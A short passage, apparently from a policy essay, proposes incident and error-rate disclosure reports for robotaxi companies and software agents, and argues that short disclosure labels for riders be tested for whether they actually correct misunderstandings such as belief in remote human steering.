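The regulator's report would break down the same fields by city, hour, road type and software version, and would add the rates of wrong answers and a description of each serious incident. Robotaxi companies could send it to the federal safety regulator and the states. Most software agents have no equivalent regulator, but their business customers could require the report by contract, and the outside bodies that Feng and colleagues have in mind could check it.

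Someone should test the short labels before any government requires them, because the disclosure on robot videos corrected few viewers' mistakes. If many riders who have read the label still think someone in the Philippines is steering, the label needs rewriting, even if it is accurate.
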